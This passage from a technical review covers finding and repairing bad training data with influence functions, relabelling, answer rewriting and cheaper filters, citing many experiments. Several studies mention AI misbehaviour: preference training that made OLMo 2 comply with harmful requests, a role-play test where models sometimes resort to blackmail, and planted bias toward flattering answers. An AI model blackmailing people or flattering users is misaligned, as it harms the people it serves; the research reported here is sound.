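S(z) = (1/m) Σⱼ s(z, qⱼ)

The training examples with the most negative scores do the most harm to the trusted ones. These scores can expose errors even when the errors support one another. In the toy model with ten corrupted copies, if the trusted set is the correct point (4,4), each corrupted copy scores −2.05 and the three clean points all have positive scores. Rare but correct examples are also less likely to be mistaken for noise, because examples unrelated to the trusted set score near zero. The drawbacks are that someone has to provide the trusted examples and that the search will miss errors that don't affect them.

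Dau, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues tried this on 52,000 C programs that solve 104 different tasks (*Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora*, 2022). Each program's label is the task it solves, and the researchers changed the labels of a random 10% of each class. The table shows, for two models of source code, the percentage of the lowest-scoring programs that were noisy.

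| Model and method | Lowest 1% | Lowest 5% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN, influence function | 94.2 | 84.9 | 59.7 |
| ASTNN, TracIn | 91.1 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| CodeBERT, influence function | 64.2 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| CodeBERT, TracIn | 72.4 | 49.3 | 35.4 |

With a base rate of 10%, the influence function on CodeBERT was hardly better than chance by the end of the list.

They also tested natural noise, using 21,854 C functions that security experts had labelled as vulnerable or safe. Removing the lowest-scoring 1% and retraining CodeBERT raised accuracy from 62.91% to 63.31% with the influence function and to 63.40% with TracIn. Removing a random 1% lowered accuracy to 61.73%. Losing roughly 200 random functions shouldn't lower accuracy by more than a point, so chance in training probably accounts for much of these differences. They also tried several other amounts, of which 1% worked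 best, and they don't report whether the deleted labels were wrong.

The trusted set consisted of validation examples whose labels the trained model predicted with high confidence, and nobody had checked them by hand. This is convenient, but a model that has learned a systematic error will also confidently predict validation labels that contain the same error.

Averaging over the trusted set can hide the signal as well. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, found that a correct example almost always helps other correct examples of its own class, while its effect on other classes is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. A mislabelled example does clear harm only to its true class. With ten classes, an average over the whole trusted set therefore combines one useful score with nine that are mostly noise.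 Since nobody knows the true class in advance, they average within each class k and take the lowest result:

S(z) = minₖ (1/mₖ) Σⱼ s(z, qₖⱼ)

They planted random label errors in film reviews, sentence pairs, pairs of code fragments and names in news text. The class-based scores found more of these errors than the ordinary scores did and varied less, except when the method used cosines, which already prevent a few trusted examples with long gradients from dominating. Cosines rescale both gradients, and they suggest rescaling only the trusted example's, which would keep the length of the training example's gradient as a sign of error.

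Myrtakis and colleagues also saw positive and negative scores cancel out, and summing scores over the trusted set performed worst of the methods they compared. The class-based version did not beat self-influence on randomly flipped labels either. Translation has no classes to average within, but Pan and colleagues applied a similar rule when they kept only the training pairs that helped all 256 queries, which required each pair's lowest score to be positive.

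### Biased labels

Trusted sets are more useful for labelling bias, in which the errors all go in one direction. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, took handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. Their queries were the correctly labelled test images that the resulting model got wrong. A suitable threshold caught almost 90% of the flipped images (about 1,070) and only 0.40% of the others (about 40), a precision of about 96%. They knew which images they had flipped when they reported this threshold.

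Wrong labels were much harder to find in chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative and computed scores from the last layer of an 18-layer network. Images with changed labels still tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled ones also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels, compared with fewer than two expected by chance.

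Preference data, which developers use to train reward models, consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. These labels can also be biased in one direction. For example, people who compare long answers may simply choose the longer one. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) planted this bias by flipping 6.56% of 15,000 labels in favor of the longer answer. Its trusted set was 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. With Llama-3-8B as the reward model, influence scores detected the flipped labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. For a planted bias towards flattering or agreeable answers, with 4.17% of labels flipped and 171 trusted pairs, the figure was 0.711. Other scoring methods, such as distance from the trusted examples, reached about 0.6.

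As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the bias, so the method is practical for a small team. The pairs had to resemble the training data, since a trusted set from a different collection lowered the area to 0.620. The researchers also had to know the bias in advance, because they chose trusted pairs that opposed it.

Min and colleagues also checked natural noise by hand, which few studies do. They ranked the original, unflipped data with the same kind of trusted set and asked people to judge the 100 pairs ranked most harmful. These contained 47 wrong labels, 38 correct ones and 15 ties, while a random sample of 100 contained only 13 wrong labels. An annotator who follows the ranking would therefore find errors more than three times as fast as one who checks pairs at random, but automatically deleting the top-ranked pairs would remove almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

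Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested automatic deletion on natural noise. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and scored the pairs by their influence on 100 validation pairs. Removing the worst 10% worked best, raising accuracy by 1.5 points over training on all the pairs, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Removing the 10% ranked worst by plain gradient products did about as well as removing pairs at random.

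Their 100 validation pairs were a random sample that nobody had checked. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy, and at that rate 20 to 40 of the 100 pairs would have had the wrong label. To save compute, they had also removed the posts that the summaries described, so the model's input contained nothing to check a summary's accuracy against.

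## Deleting, correcting or rewriting the examples found

In most experiments so far, researchers deleted the top-ranked examples. Developers can also give those examples less weight in training, change their labels, write new targets for them, or ask a person to decide what to do with each one.

Deletion and downweighting are versions of the same operation. Training normally minimises the sum of the losses on all examples. Multiplying each loss by a weight gives

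Σᵢ wᵢ L(zᵢ; θ)

Ordinary training gives every example a weight wᵢ of 1, deletion gives the suspects a weight of 0, and downweighting gives them a weight in between. Neither deletion nor downweighting requires knowing the right target. Deletion does harm when a suspect is a rare but correct example. Downweighting limits that harm when the list mixes good and bad examples, and the bandit curriculum did something similar for whole groups of examples. But the model still learns the wrong word from a mistranslation at half weight, and no other example counteracts the error if no other pair contains the same source word.

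Changing a label assumes that the example is mislabelled and that someone knows the right label. Min and colleagues checked the 100 top-ranked preference pairs by hand, and automatically swapping the labels of all 100 would have fixed 47 errors and created 38 new ones. Rewriting a translation or an answer takes more work than swapping a label. It can be done by a person, by a rule that replaces "January" with "August", or by another language model, whose mistakes then enter the training data. Human review is the safest choice for a list as mixed as the one Min and colleagues checked, but it is slow.

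### Why deletion can do so little

The toy model y = θx shows how deleting only part of a group of similar errors can have little effect. The version with three clean points and ten copies of the corrupted point (2,8) predicts 12.9 for an input of 4, when it should predict 4. The table compares deleting some of the copies with correcting them to (2,2).

| Copies treated | Prediction after deletion | Prediction after correction |
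|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Deleting five of the ten copies barely helps, because the other five still outweigh the clean points. Correcting the same five instead helps more, because each correction removes a wrong example and adds a right one.

The planted translation errors would behave similarly. With a perfect ranking, deleting the top 10% of the August pool would leave 17% of the remaining August pairs wrong, while correcting the same pairs would leave 8% wrong. For Türkei, deletion would leave "New Zealand" in 54% of the remaining pairs and correction in 48%, so only correction would make the right translation the more common one.

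An influence score also estimates the effect of only a tiny change in one example's weight. Adding up the scores of many examples assumes that each example's effect stays the same as the others are removed. In the toy model, the summed scores predict that deleting all ten copies will lower the loss on (4,4) by 20.5, but the loss falls by 39.5. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, also report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing sets of examples, even in logistic regression, and especially when there are about as many parameters as examples, or more. Summed scores are therefore a poor guide to how many examples to delete.

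Deletion can work well when it removes nearly everything on a subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes language models pretrained on data without material on biological risks. After further training on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, these models still did noticeably worse than the baseline on a test of that knowledge. But a topic filter can discard correct statements along with wrong ones, and repairing the August error requires keeping the correct August pairs.

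### Changing labels by formula

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) worked out in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* when changing a label should help more than deleting the example. Their method, RDIA, trains a model, uses influence scores on a small clean validation set to find harmful training examples, relabels them and trains again.

With two classes, let φ be the probability that the trained model gives to an example's present label. The loss is −log φ, and flipping the label turns it into −log(1 − φ). The example's gradient therefore changes by

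∇(−log(1 − φ)) − ∇(−log φ) = −(1 / (1 − φ)) ∇(−log φ)

Deletion only removes the old gradient, a change of −∇(−log φ), so the predicted effect of flipping the label is 1/(1 − φ) times that of deletion. If the model gives a wrong label a probability φ of 10%, flipping it should help 1.1 times as much as deleting it, and at 90%, ten times as much. The advantage is largest for wrong labels that the model has learned well, which self-influence tends to miss.

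With more than two classes, the method doesn't know which of the other labels is right, so it spreads the new label over all of them. If the present label is m and there are K classes, m gets a weight of zero and every other class k gets

y′ₖ = log(1 − φₘ) / ((K − 1) log φₖ)

These weights make the new loss exactly −log(1 − φₘ), as in the two-class case. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the current label is the first, the other two get weights of 0.38 and 0.20. The weights do not have to add up to one. Kong and colleagues aim to improve the model and do not try to recover the true label, so the relabelled data may be useless for any other purpose.

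They prove that relabelling lowers the test loss more than deletion does, but the proof assumes that every change is infinitesimal and that examples affect the loss independently. Groups of similar errors violate both assumptions. In experiments with logistic regression on ten datasets without planted noise, relabelling gave the lowest test loss, or tied for it, on nine. Many of the gains were tiny. The table shows some of the larger ones and the results for two neural networks on CIFAR-10.

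| Data and model | All data | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.0914 | 0.0731 | 0.0649 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.5170 | 0.5083 | 0.4920 |
| Two handwritten digits, logistic regression | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0207 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1.1641 | 1.1721 | 1.2631 |
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 0.7744 | 0.7859 | 0.6052 |

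LeNet was too simple to classify these pictures well, and Kong and colleagues think its mistakes spoiled the search for harmful examples. Relabelling examples based on a poor model did more damage than deleting them.

They also deliberately mislabelled some of the 11,684 training images of handwritten digits. The next table gives the test loss for two cut-offs, with the number of relabelled images in brackets.

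| Wrong labels planted | No relabelling | Stricter cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0245 | 0.0207 (71) | 0.0903 (530) |
| 20% | 0.2567 | 0.0315 (1,721) | 0.0392 (1,804) |
| 50% | 0.6942 | 0.0519 (4,139) | 0.0410 (4,193) |
| 80% | 1.5975 | 0.0465 (6,545) | 0.0405 (6,589) |

On the clean data, the looser cut-off changed 530 labels that were presumably right, and the loss nearly quadrupled. Relabelling succeeded at 80% only because the validation set was clean, since the training labels alone would teach the model to confuse the two digits. When 40% of the labels were wrong, relabelling reduced the loss from 0.52 to 0.34 using 100 validation images and to 0.08 using 1,000. Neural networks with planted noise benefited less, because the influence scores were not accurate enough to find all the wrong labels.

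If relabelling training examples corrects a prediction, that doesn't prove the old labels were wrong. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always reverse a chosen prediction of a two-class model with a convex loss. The same technique could presumably turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

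Relabelling has also worked on errors that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Preference training made the model comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how well they matched this change in the model's hidden states, rather than by an influence score. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the preferred answer was a requested poem mocking a public figure's looks.

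Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers to 120 new prompts by 63%. Swapping the labels of the same pairs reduced them by 78% but slightly lowered the model's maths score. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data. Removing all the data from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84% without lowering the maths score. If one faulty process produced the errors, removing everything it produced may therefore be simpler and more effective than ranking individual examples. In translation, the equivalent would be to remove a badly aligned website from the corpus.

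### Asking a person about two examples at once

A model may suspect a correct example because it has already learned from a wrong one. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, designed a method called CINCER for this situation. It handles labelled data that arrives one example at a time. For each new example, it computes

margin = P(predicted label) − P(given label)

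using the probabilities from the current model. If the margin is above a threshold, which was 0.2 in the experiments, the example is suspicious. CINCER then searches the existing training data for a counter-example, the training example that does most to make the given label look improbable. This is an influence search with the suspicious example as the query, limited to training examples that carry the label the model predicted. The annotator sees both and can correct either or both.

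Suppose a new picture of a 7 is correctly labelled 7, but the model predicts 1 because an older picture of a 7 is mislabelled as 1. The annotator sees the two pictures side by side, keeps the new label and corrects the old one. If the tool had shown only the new picture, the error would have stayed in the training set, where it could cause more wrong predictions.

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on income records, breast cancer measurements, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with 20% of the labels wrong at random. They started each test with only 100 or 500 examples and repeated it five times with different errors. CINCER corrected 33% to 80% more examples than a version without counter-examples and one that deleted suspect counter-examples instead of relabelling them. Relabelling also led to more accurate models than deletion. In general, CINCER found about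 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for other methods that asked a similar number of questions. Only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label.

LiSSA's estimates were unstable, so Teso and colleagues replaced the Hessian in the search with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from gradients of the model's own predictions and never has negative curvature. Even with the matrix restricted to the last layer of the network, the search found more wrong counter-examples than it did with LiSSA.

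The experiments seem to have used the original labels in place of a human annotator, so they don't measure how often a real person would choose wrongly or how long each decision would take. The errors were also random, and Teso and colleagues suggest that systematic errors would require showing whole groups of counter-examples. Still, showing counter-examples should suit translation, where a pair with the wrong month is easy to overlook by itself. An annotator who sees it next to a pair that translates August correctly would probably notice the conflict at once.

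### Rewriting the answers

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting, giving extra weight to and rewriting the same influential examples. They fine-tuned four open language models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 64,000 instruction examples. They wanted to change abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

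Their query was 300 such questions, each paired with a short reply that declines to answer. Most of the questions had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example raised the probability of these replies, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each set making up 2.5% of the data. According to the scores, the top examples should encourage abstention and the bottom ones discourage it. In one of the bottom examples, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer offers a vague comparison.

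Luo and colleagues then changed one of these sets and retrained the model. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the answers. To encourage abstention, they drew the new answers from 80 stock sentences that decline to answer. To discourage it, they used 20 that agree to help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." They made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples. All runs for a given model started from the same parameters and used the same data order.

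Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Changing the weight or using more examples did not make the results consistent. Rewriting changed abstention in the intended direction, and the effect generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer after rewriting with the sentences that decline to answer.

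| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The comparison with random examples matters most here, because training on 1,600 refusals could make a model refuse more often regardless of which questions they answered. Rewriting the influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all four models. On OLMo2-1B, examples chosen by EK-FAC also had a larger and more lasting effect than those chosen by TRAK, plain gradient products, training loss or several other measures.

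Deleting an example with instruction x and answer y removes the gradient ∇L(x, y). Rewriting the answer as y′ has a stronger effect because it also adds ∇L(x, y′), which pushes the model towards the desired behaviour. Luo and colleagues scored the rewritten bottom examples with the original model and found that the examples' influence had changed sign. The bottom examples may also leave more room for improvement, since many of the top ones presumably declined to answer already.

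Rewriting had some side effects. The share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions fell from 77% to 68% after rewriting the bottom examples. On GSM8K, the smallest model's score fell from 38.7% to about 36%, although rewriting random examples lowered it by a similar amount.

They also ranked the data for OLMo2-7B using harmful requests and refusals as the query, and made the same changes. In the next table, higher scores are better. WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain harmful requests that the model should refuse. XSTest checks whether the model also refuses harmless requests, such as questions that sound dangerous.

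| Training data | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Bottom examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Top examples at double weight | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Random examples rewritten to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Bottom examples rewritten to refuse | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Top examples rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |

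Rewriting the top examples raised the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.880, but the XSTest score fell by half. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed that drop. When the researchers instead rewrote the answers to comply, choosing the top examples over random ones made little difference on WildJailbreak, where the score fell to 0.334 with the top examples and 0.346 with random ones. It made a larger difference on HarmBench, where the score fell to 0.416 with the top examples and 0.631 with random ones.

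These experiments tested abstention and refusal, so any conclusion about repairing mistranslations is an inference. A model can decline almost any request with the same stock sentence, but each mistranslation needs its own correct translation. A rule that changes the month would correct the August error, while a half-translated sentence would need a translator. Luo and colleagues expect their method to suit behaviours for which the right kind of answer is obvious. But the toy calculation gives a separate reason to prefer correction, which applies to any error that many examples share.

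Computing the ranking once for a small model may be enough. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the other three models, and rewriting these examples still usually worked much better than rewriting random ones. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that self-influence rankings change a lot with the architecture, but the size of the effect varied between models.

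### When the remaining data fills the gap

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove ordinary habits from a language model. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B with LoRA on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples for each behaviour with EK-FAC, with methods based on hidden states, and with another language model as judge. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

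For every behaviour except refusal, deleting the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than deleting the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Deleting by one ranking seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had gone badly, and the model's scores on all the other behaviours were also close to those from before fine-tuning.

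Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and most of the habits still appeared. Their best guess is that the model learned them before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings them out. An earlier stage of training had included instruction data similar to the fine-tuning set. When they started from a version of the model saved before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for remarks about valid feelings. Refusal hardly appeared after training on coding alone, which fits the finding that it was the only habit filtering could remove.

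They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations to check that their methods could work at all. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then deleted the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained.

| Examples deleted by | Share of the bad advice deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
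| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Change in hidden states | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Trained direction in hidden states | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random choice could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC deleted slightly more of the bad advice than the method in the row below it, but the resulting model gave twice as many harmful answers. Either some of the bad examples do much more harm than others, or the results vary a lot between training runs.

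The fine-tuned model was a weak assistant, which limits the main result. It gave usable answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo-3 fine-tuned on the full data. Rosser and Lee also report that removing bold type from the training answers did not reduce bold type in the model's output. A reader who quickly repeated this test found that it did reduce bold type if the change covered more than the coding examples. However, the reader's starting model used bold type 69% of the time, compared with 29% in the original test, so the two results are hard to compare.

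Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) directly compares deleting examples with replacing them. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers written either by a stronger Gemini model or by other companies' models. After training on the Gemini answers, the model's outputs often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Training on the other companies' answers didn't cause this error.

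A date appeared in at least one of the two answers to 734 of the prompts. The error went away when the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with the other models' answers, but remained almost as common when they dropped the prompts. They found the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts in a test where models sometimes resort to blackmail. The remaining Gemini answers seem to be enough to produce the behaviour, but the researchers couldn't tell why. The model may generalise from milder versions of the behaviour, or it may infer from the other answers what kind of assistant it is and adopt the behaviour as part of that character. Google DeepMind adds that attribution based on removing a few examples is suitable when the behaviour depends on those few, but not when any large enough part of the data would produce it.

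A wrong month in a translation should be closer to the first case, since a model doesn't learn to translate August as January from pairs about trade or football. An invented name or a confident wrong answer may be closer to the second. If random deletions reduce an error as much as targeted ones do, replacing the answers is a better next step than deleting more examples.

### Noise that may not need removing

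Training on wrong answers sometimes does less harm than expected. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The people who made the datasets wrote some of the solutions, and a stronger language model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote others. The researchers sorted Gemma's solutions by whether the final answer was right or wrong.

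On competition maths, fine-tuning on model-written solutions raised accuracy to as much as 23% for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 17% and 19% for human solutions. Even model-written solutions with wrong final answers improved accuracy more than correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because many wrong solutions contain mostly valid steps, and because models learn more easily from another language model's wording. Paraphrasing the human solutions with a language model also improved the results, which supports the second reason.

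Correctness may still matter, because the human and model-written solutions differ in style as well as in accuracy. A better test for data cleaning is to compare right and wrong solutions by the same writer. Chandra and colleagues did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. After training on wrong solutions, the three models solved 16%, 21% and 18% of new puzzles, up from almost none. After training on right solutions, they solved about twice as many: 36%, 38% and 34%.

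The type of mistake also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that language models tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but that even a few logical errors that spoil all the later steps do a lot of harm. Isolated slips probably do little damage because they are all different, so no single mistake appears often enough for the model to learn it. The August error is also confined to one word, but it is the same every time, so a model can learn it without any visible loss in general quality. Results on average accuracy therefore justify leaving scattered slips alone, but they don't justify ignoring an error that users keep reporting.

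Later training might also undo some of the harm. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, could teach a model to stop getting sums wrong if a program checks the results. Chandra and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which models improved at reasoning even with incorrect rewards. That result concerns errors in the reward, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning repairs a model fine-tuned on wrong solutions. This repair would also need a reliable automatic check, which is easier to build for sums than for translations or summaries.

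### Checking the repair

After changing the data, a developer needs to check whether the change fixed the error and whether the choice of examples contributed to the fix. The failures above suggest the following procedure.

1. Start every run from the same saved model and use the same data order. Giving a deleted example a weight of zero, instead of taking it out of the file, keeps all the other examples in the same batches.
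2. Repeat the comparison with at least three seeds. Each seed sets its own data order, and the changed and unchanged runs for that seed should share it.
3. Include a matched random control that makes the same change to the same number of random examples. If the repair rewrites answers, the control should rewrite answers too. For an error about one word, a stricter control picks random pairs that contain the word, since deleting any August pairs changes how much the model learns about August.
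4. Count the error on new inputs that played no part in the search. With 200 new sentences about August, a fall in the error rate from 80% to 60% is more than four times its standard error. With nine sentences, it would be less than two sentences' difference.
5. Test for the opposite error as well. After the August repair, the model should still translate Januar as January, and after a repair that encourages refusal, it should still answer harmless questions.
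6. Measure general quality in every run. A model that has trained badly may stop making an error only because it has stopped doing the task properly.

With three seeds, this takes nine training runs, three each for the original data, the repaired data and the random control. The translation model in the August experiment trained in six hours, so nine runs would take 54 hours on one machine. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took up most of the time and money in their project, even with LoRA and a small sample of the data. If the budget allows only a few runs, it is better to test one ranking with a proper control than several rankings without one.

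## Influence methods compared with cheaper ways to find bad data

An influence search computes a gradient for every training example it considers, while a text search doesn't need the model. The extra computation is worthwhile only if influence scores find harmful examples that simpler methods miss. Word matching has often beaten influence methods at finding text that states a fact, but influence methods have done better at finding text that changes a model's answer.

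### Searching the text

Searching for the August swap with a regular expression takes minutes, and anyone can see why a pair matched. But someone has to know the pattern first, and a search for "January" misses "Jan." and "25/1".

BM25 needs only a query, such as the wrong translation with its source. It adds up a score for each query word w that also occurs in a training example d:

score = Σ idf(w) · f(k + 1) / (f + k)

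Here f is the number of times w occurs in d, and k is a constant, often 1.2. This version applies to examples of average length, and the full formula gives longer ones lower scores. The weight idf(w) is about ln(1 + N/n) for a rare word that occurs in n of N examples. In the corpus of Lam and colleagues, "August" occurs in about 1,540 of three million pairs and has a weight of 7.6, while a word in two thirds of all pairs has a weight of 0.4. A correct August pair contains the word twice, once in each language, and scores 10.4, because repeating a word adds little to the score. A pair with "August" and "January" scores about 15 if the two months are equally rare. BM25 should therefore rank the wrong pairs above the correct ones, unless other rare words in the query outweigh the months.

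Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists using cosine similarity. The numbers can come from a general text-embedding model or from the hidden states of the trained model. This method finds paraphrases that share no words with the query, but it barely distinguishes two sentences that differ only in the month.

### Loss, training dynamics and confident learning

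A forward pass through the trained model gives the loss on each training example, and a high loss suggests a wrong target. This check can miss errors the model has already learned. If the model gives "January" a probability of 60% after "August", the loss on that word is only 0.5, and the pair looks ordinary.

Training dynamics are a partial remedy. Recording the loss or the target's probability after each epoch takes little extra compute, because training computes most of these numbers anyway. Models usually learn typical correct examples early and isolated wrong ones late, so a low average probability or a late rise suggests that an example may be wrong. Myrtakis and colleagues found that influence scores also depend on when they are measured. On a table of forest data with one artificially rare class, self-influence from the first epoch found the rare examples with an F1 score (which combines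 precision and recall) of about 0.6, but self-influence summed over all ten epochs found almost none.

The study compared four ways of combining influence scores, and it set the cut-off from the true share of bad examples, which nobody knows in practice. It didn't test plain loss or model confidence. It therefore helps in choosing between influence scores but doesn't show that any of them is worth the computation it requires.

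Confident learning flags labels that conflict with the model's predicted probabilities, preferably on examples held out of training. Suppose a text is labelled "sport", but the model gives sport 20%, health 70% and politics 10%. The label's self-confidence is the probability the model gives it, 0.2. Its margin is that probability minus the highest probability of any other label, 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. A third score divides self-confidence by the normalised entropy, which measures from 0 to 1 how evenly the probability is spread across the labels, and gives 0.27. A low value of any of these scores suggests that the label may be wrong.

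*Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) compares these scores with influence methods and with a new similarity method. The new method takes the network's representation of a text just before the output layer and uses it to find the most similar texts in a separate set of 1,000 labelled examples. If few of these neighbours share the text's label, the label is suspect. If at least about 80% of the neighbours have the same label, the method can replace the suspect label with that one.

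They deliberately mislabelled some of the 8,048 web-search snippets, which covered eight subjects, and fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on the full set. They then deleted or relabelled the 20% of examples that looked most suspicious and retrained the model. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over four seeds.

| Method | Random errors | Each class confused with one other | Errors in clusters of similar texts |
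|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 88.64 | 82.50 | 79.38 |
| Self-confidence | 86.05 | 87.36 | 78.02 |
| Influence function | 83.24 | 81.71 | 79.51 |
| TracIn | 85.48 | 81.71 | 76.67 |
| Gradient cosine | 73.81 | 83.33 | 82.23 |
| Similarity, deleted | 89.43 | 85.00 | 81.53 |
| Similarity, relabelled | 87.85 | 83.73 | 83.38 |

Self-confidence was best when the errors always confused the same classes, and similarity was best in the other two columns. The influence function never came first, but Dang and colleagues computed it with gradients from the last layer and a LiSSA estimate of the inverse Hessian, two choices that had done badly in earlier tests.

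Most methods lowered accuracy when the errors were random. Dang and colleagues suggest that random errors can act as a useful regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting its data too closely. Losing good examples may also have lowered accuracy, but the comparison did not include random deletions to separate the two causes. The three confidence scores gave identical results on film reviews, as expected, because with only two classes all three rise with the probability of the given label and so produce the same ranking.

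The similarity method needs a model that has learned the task. With 10% random errors, its detection accuracy on the snippets was 89% using the fine-tuned BERT and 62% using Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. On the film reviews, the figures were 73% and 30%.

Confident learning doesn't transfer easily to translation, where the possible targets are whole sentences instead of a few classes. Treating each target word as a label is possible, but it would fail on the August error. If a model had learned to give January 60% and August 40%, the wrong pairs would have a margin of 0.2 and the correct pairs a margin of −0.2, so the correct pairs would look suspicious.

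### Filters made for translation

Dual cross-entropy filtering uses two translation models trained on clean data, one for each direction. Let a be the average loss per word of the English given the German, and b the loss of the German given the English. The score is

|a − b| + (a + b)/2

and lower is better. A good pair with losses of 1.5 and 1.7 scores 1.8. A misaligned pair with losses of 5.0 and 5.4 scores 5.6. The first term penalises pairs that are easy to predict in only one direction, as when a short stock phrase accompanies a detailed sentence.

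A wrong month hardly affects this score. If each model gives the wrong month a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that word is 6.9, which adds about 0.7 to the average over ten words. Good pairs can easily differ by that much. A filter based on the highest loss of any word would be more sensitive, but it would also flag rare names and unusual but correct translations.

Bicleaner is a classifier trained to distinguish real translations from artificially damaged ones. Early versions used features such as sentence length and matches in a bilingual dictionary, while later ones use a pretrained multilingual network. Developers could add pairs with swapped dates and names to the damaged training examples so that it can learn to detect those errors. Sentence-embedding filters place both languages in one vector space and keep pairs whose vectors are close together. They handle paraphrases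 well but give high scores to untranslated copies, as Ranathunga and colleagues found in CCMatrix. Quality-estimation models are trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality without a reference translation. They are useful for finding fluent but poor translations, which length and dictionary checks tend to miss.

All these filters score a pair without using the model that will be trained on it. They can therefore be reused across models, but their scores can't show whether a bad pair caused a particular mistake.

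### Word matching against influence in fact tracing

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) report the best-known comparison in which influence methods did worse, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out. They then asked it about facts it had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and searched for the sentences that stated each fact.

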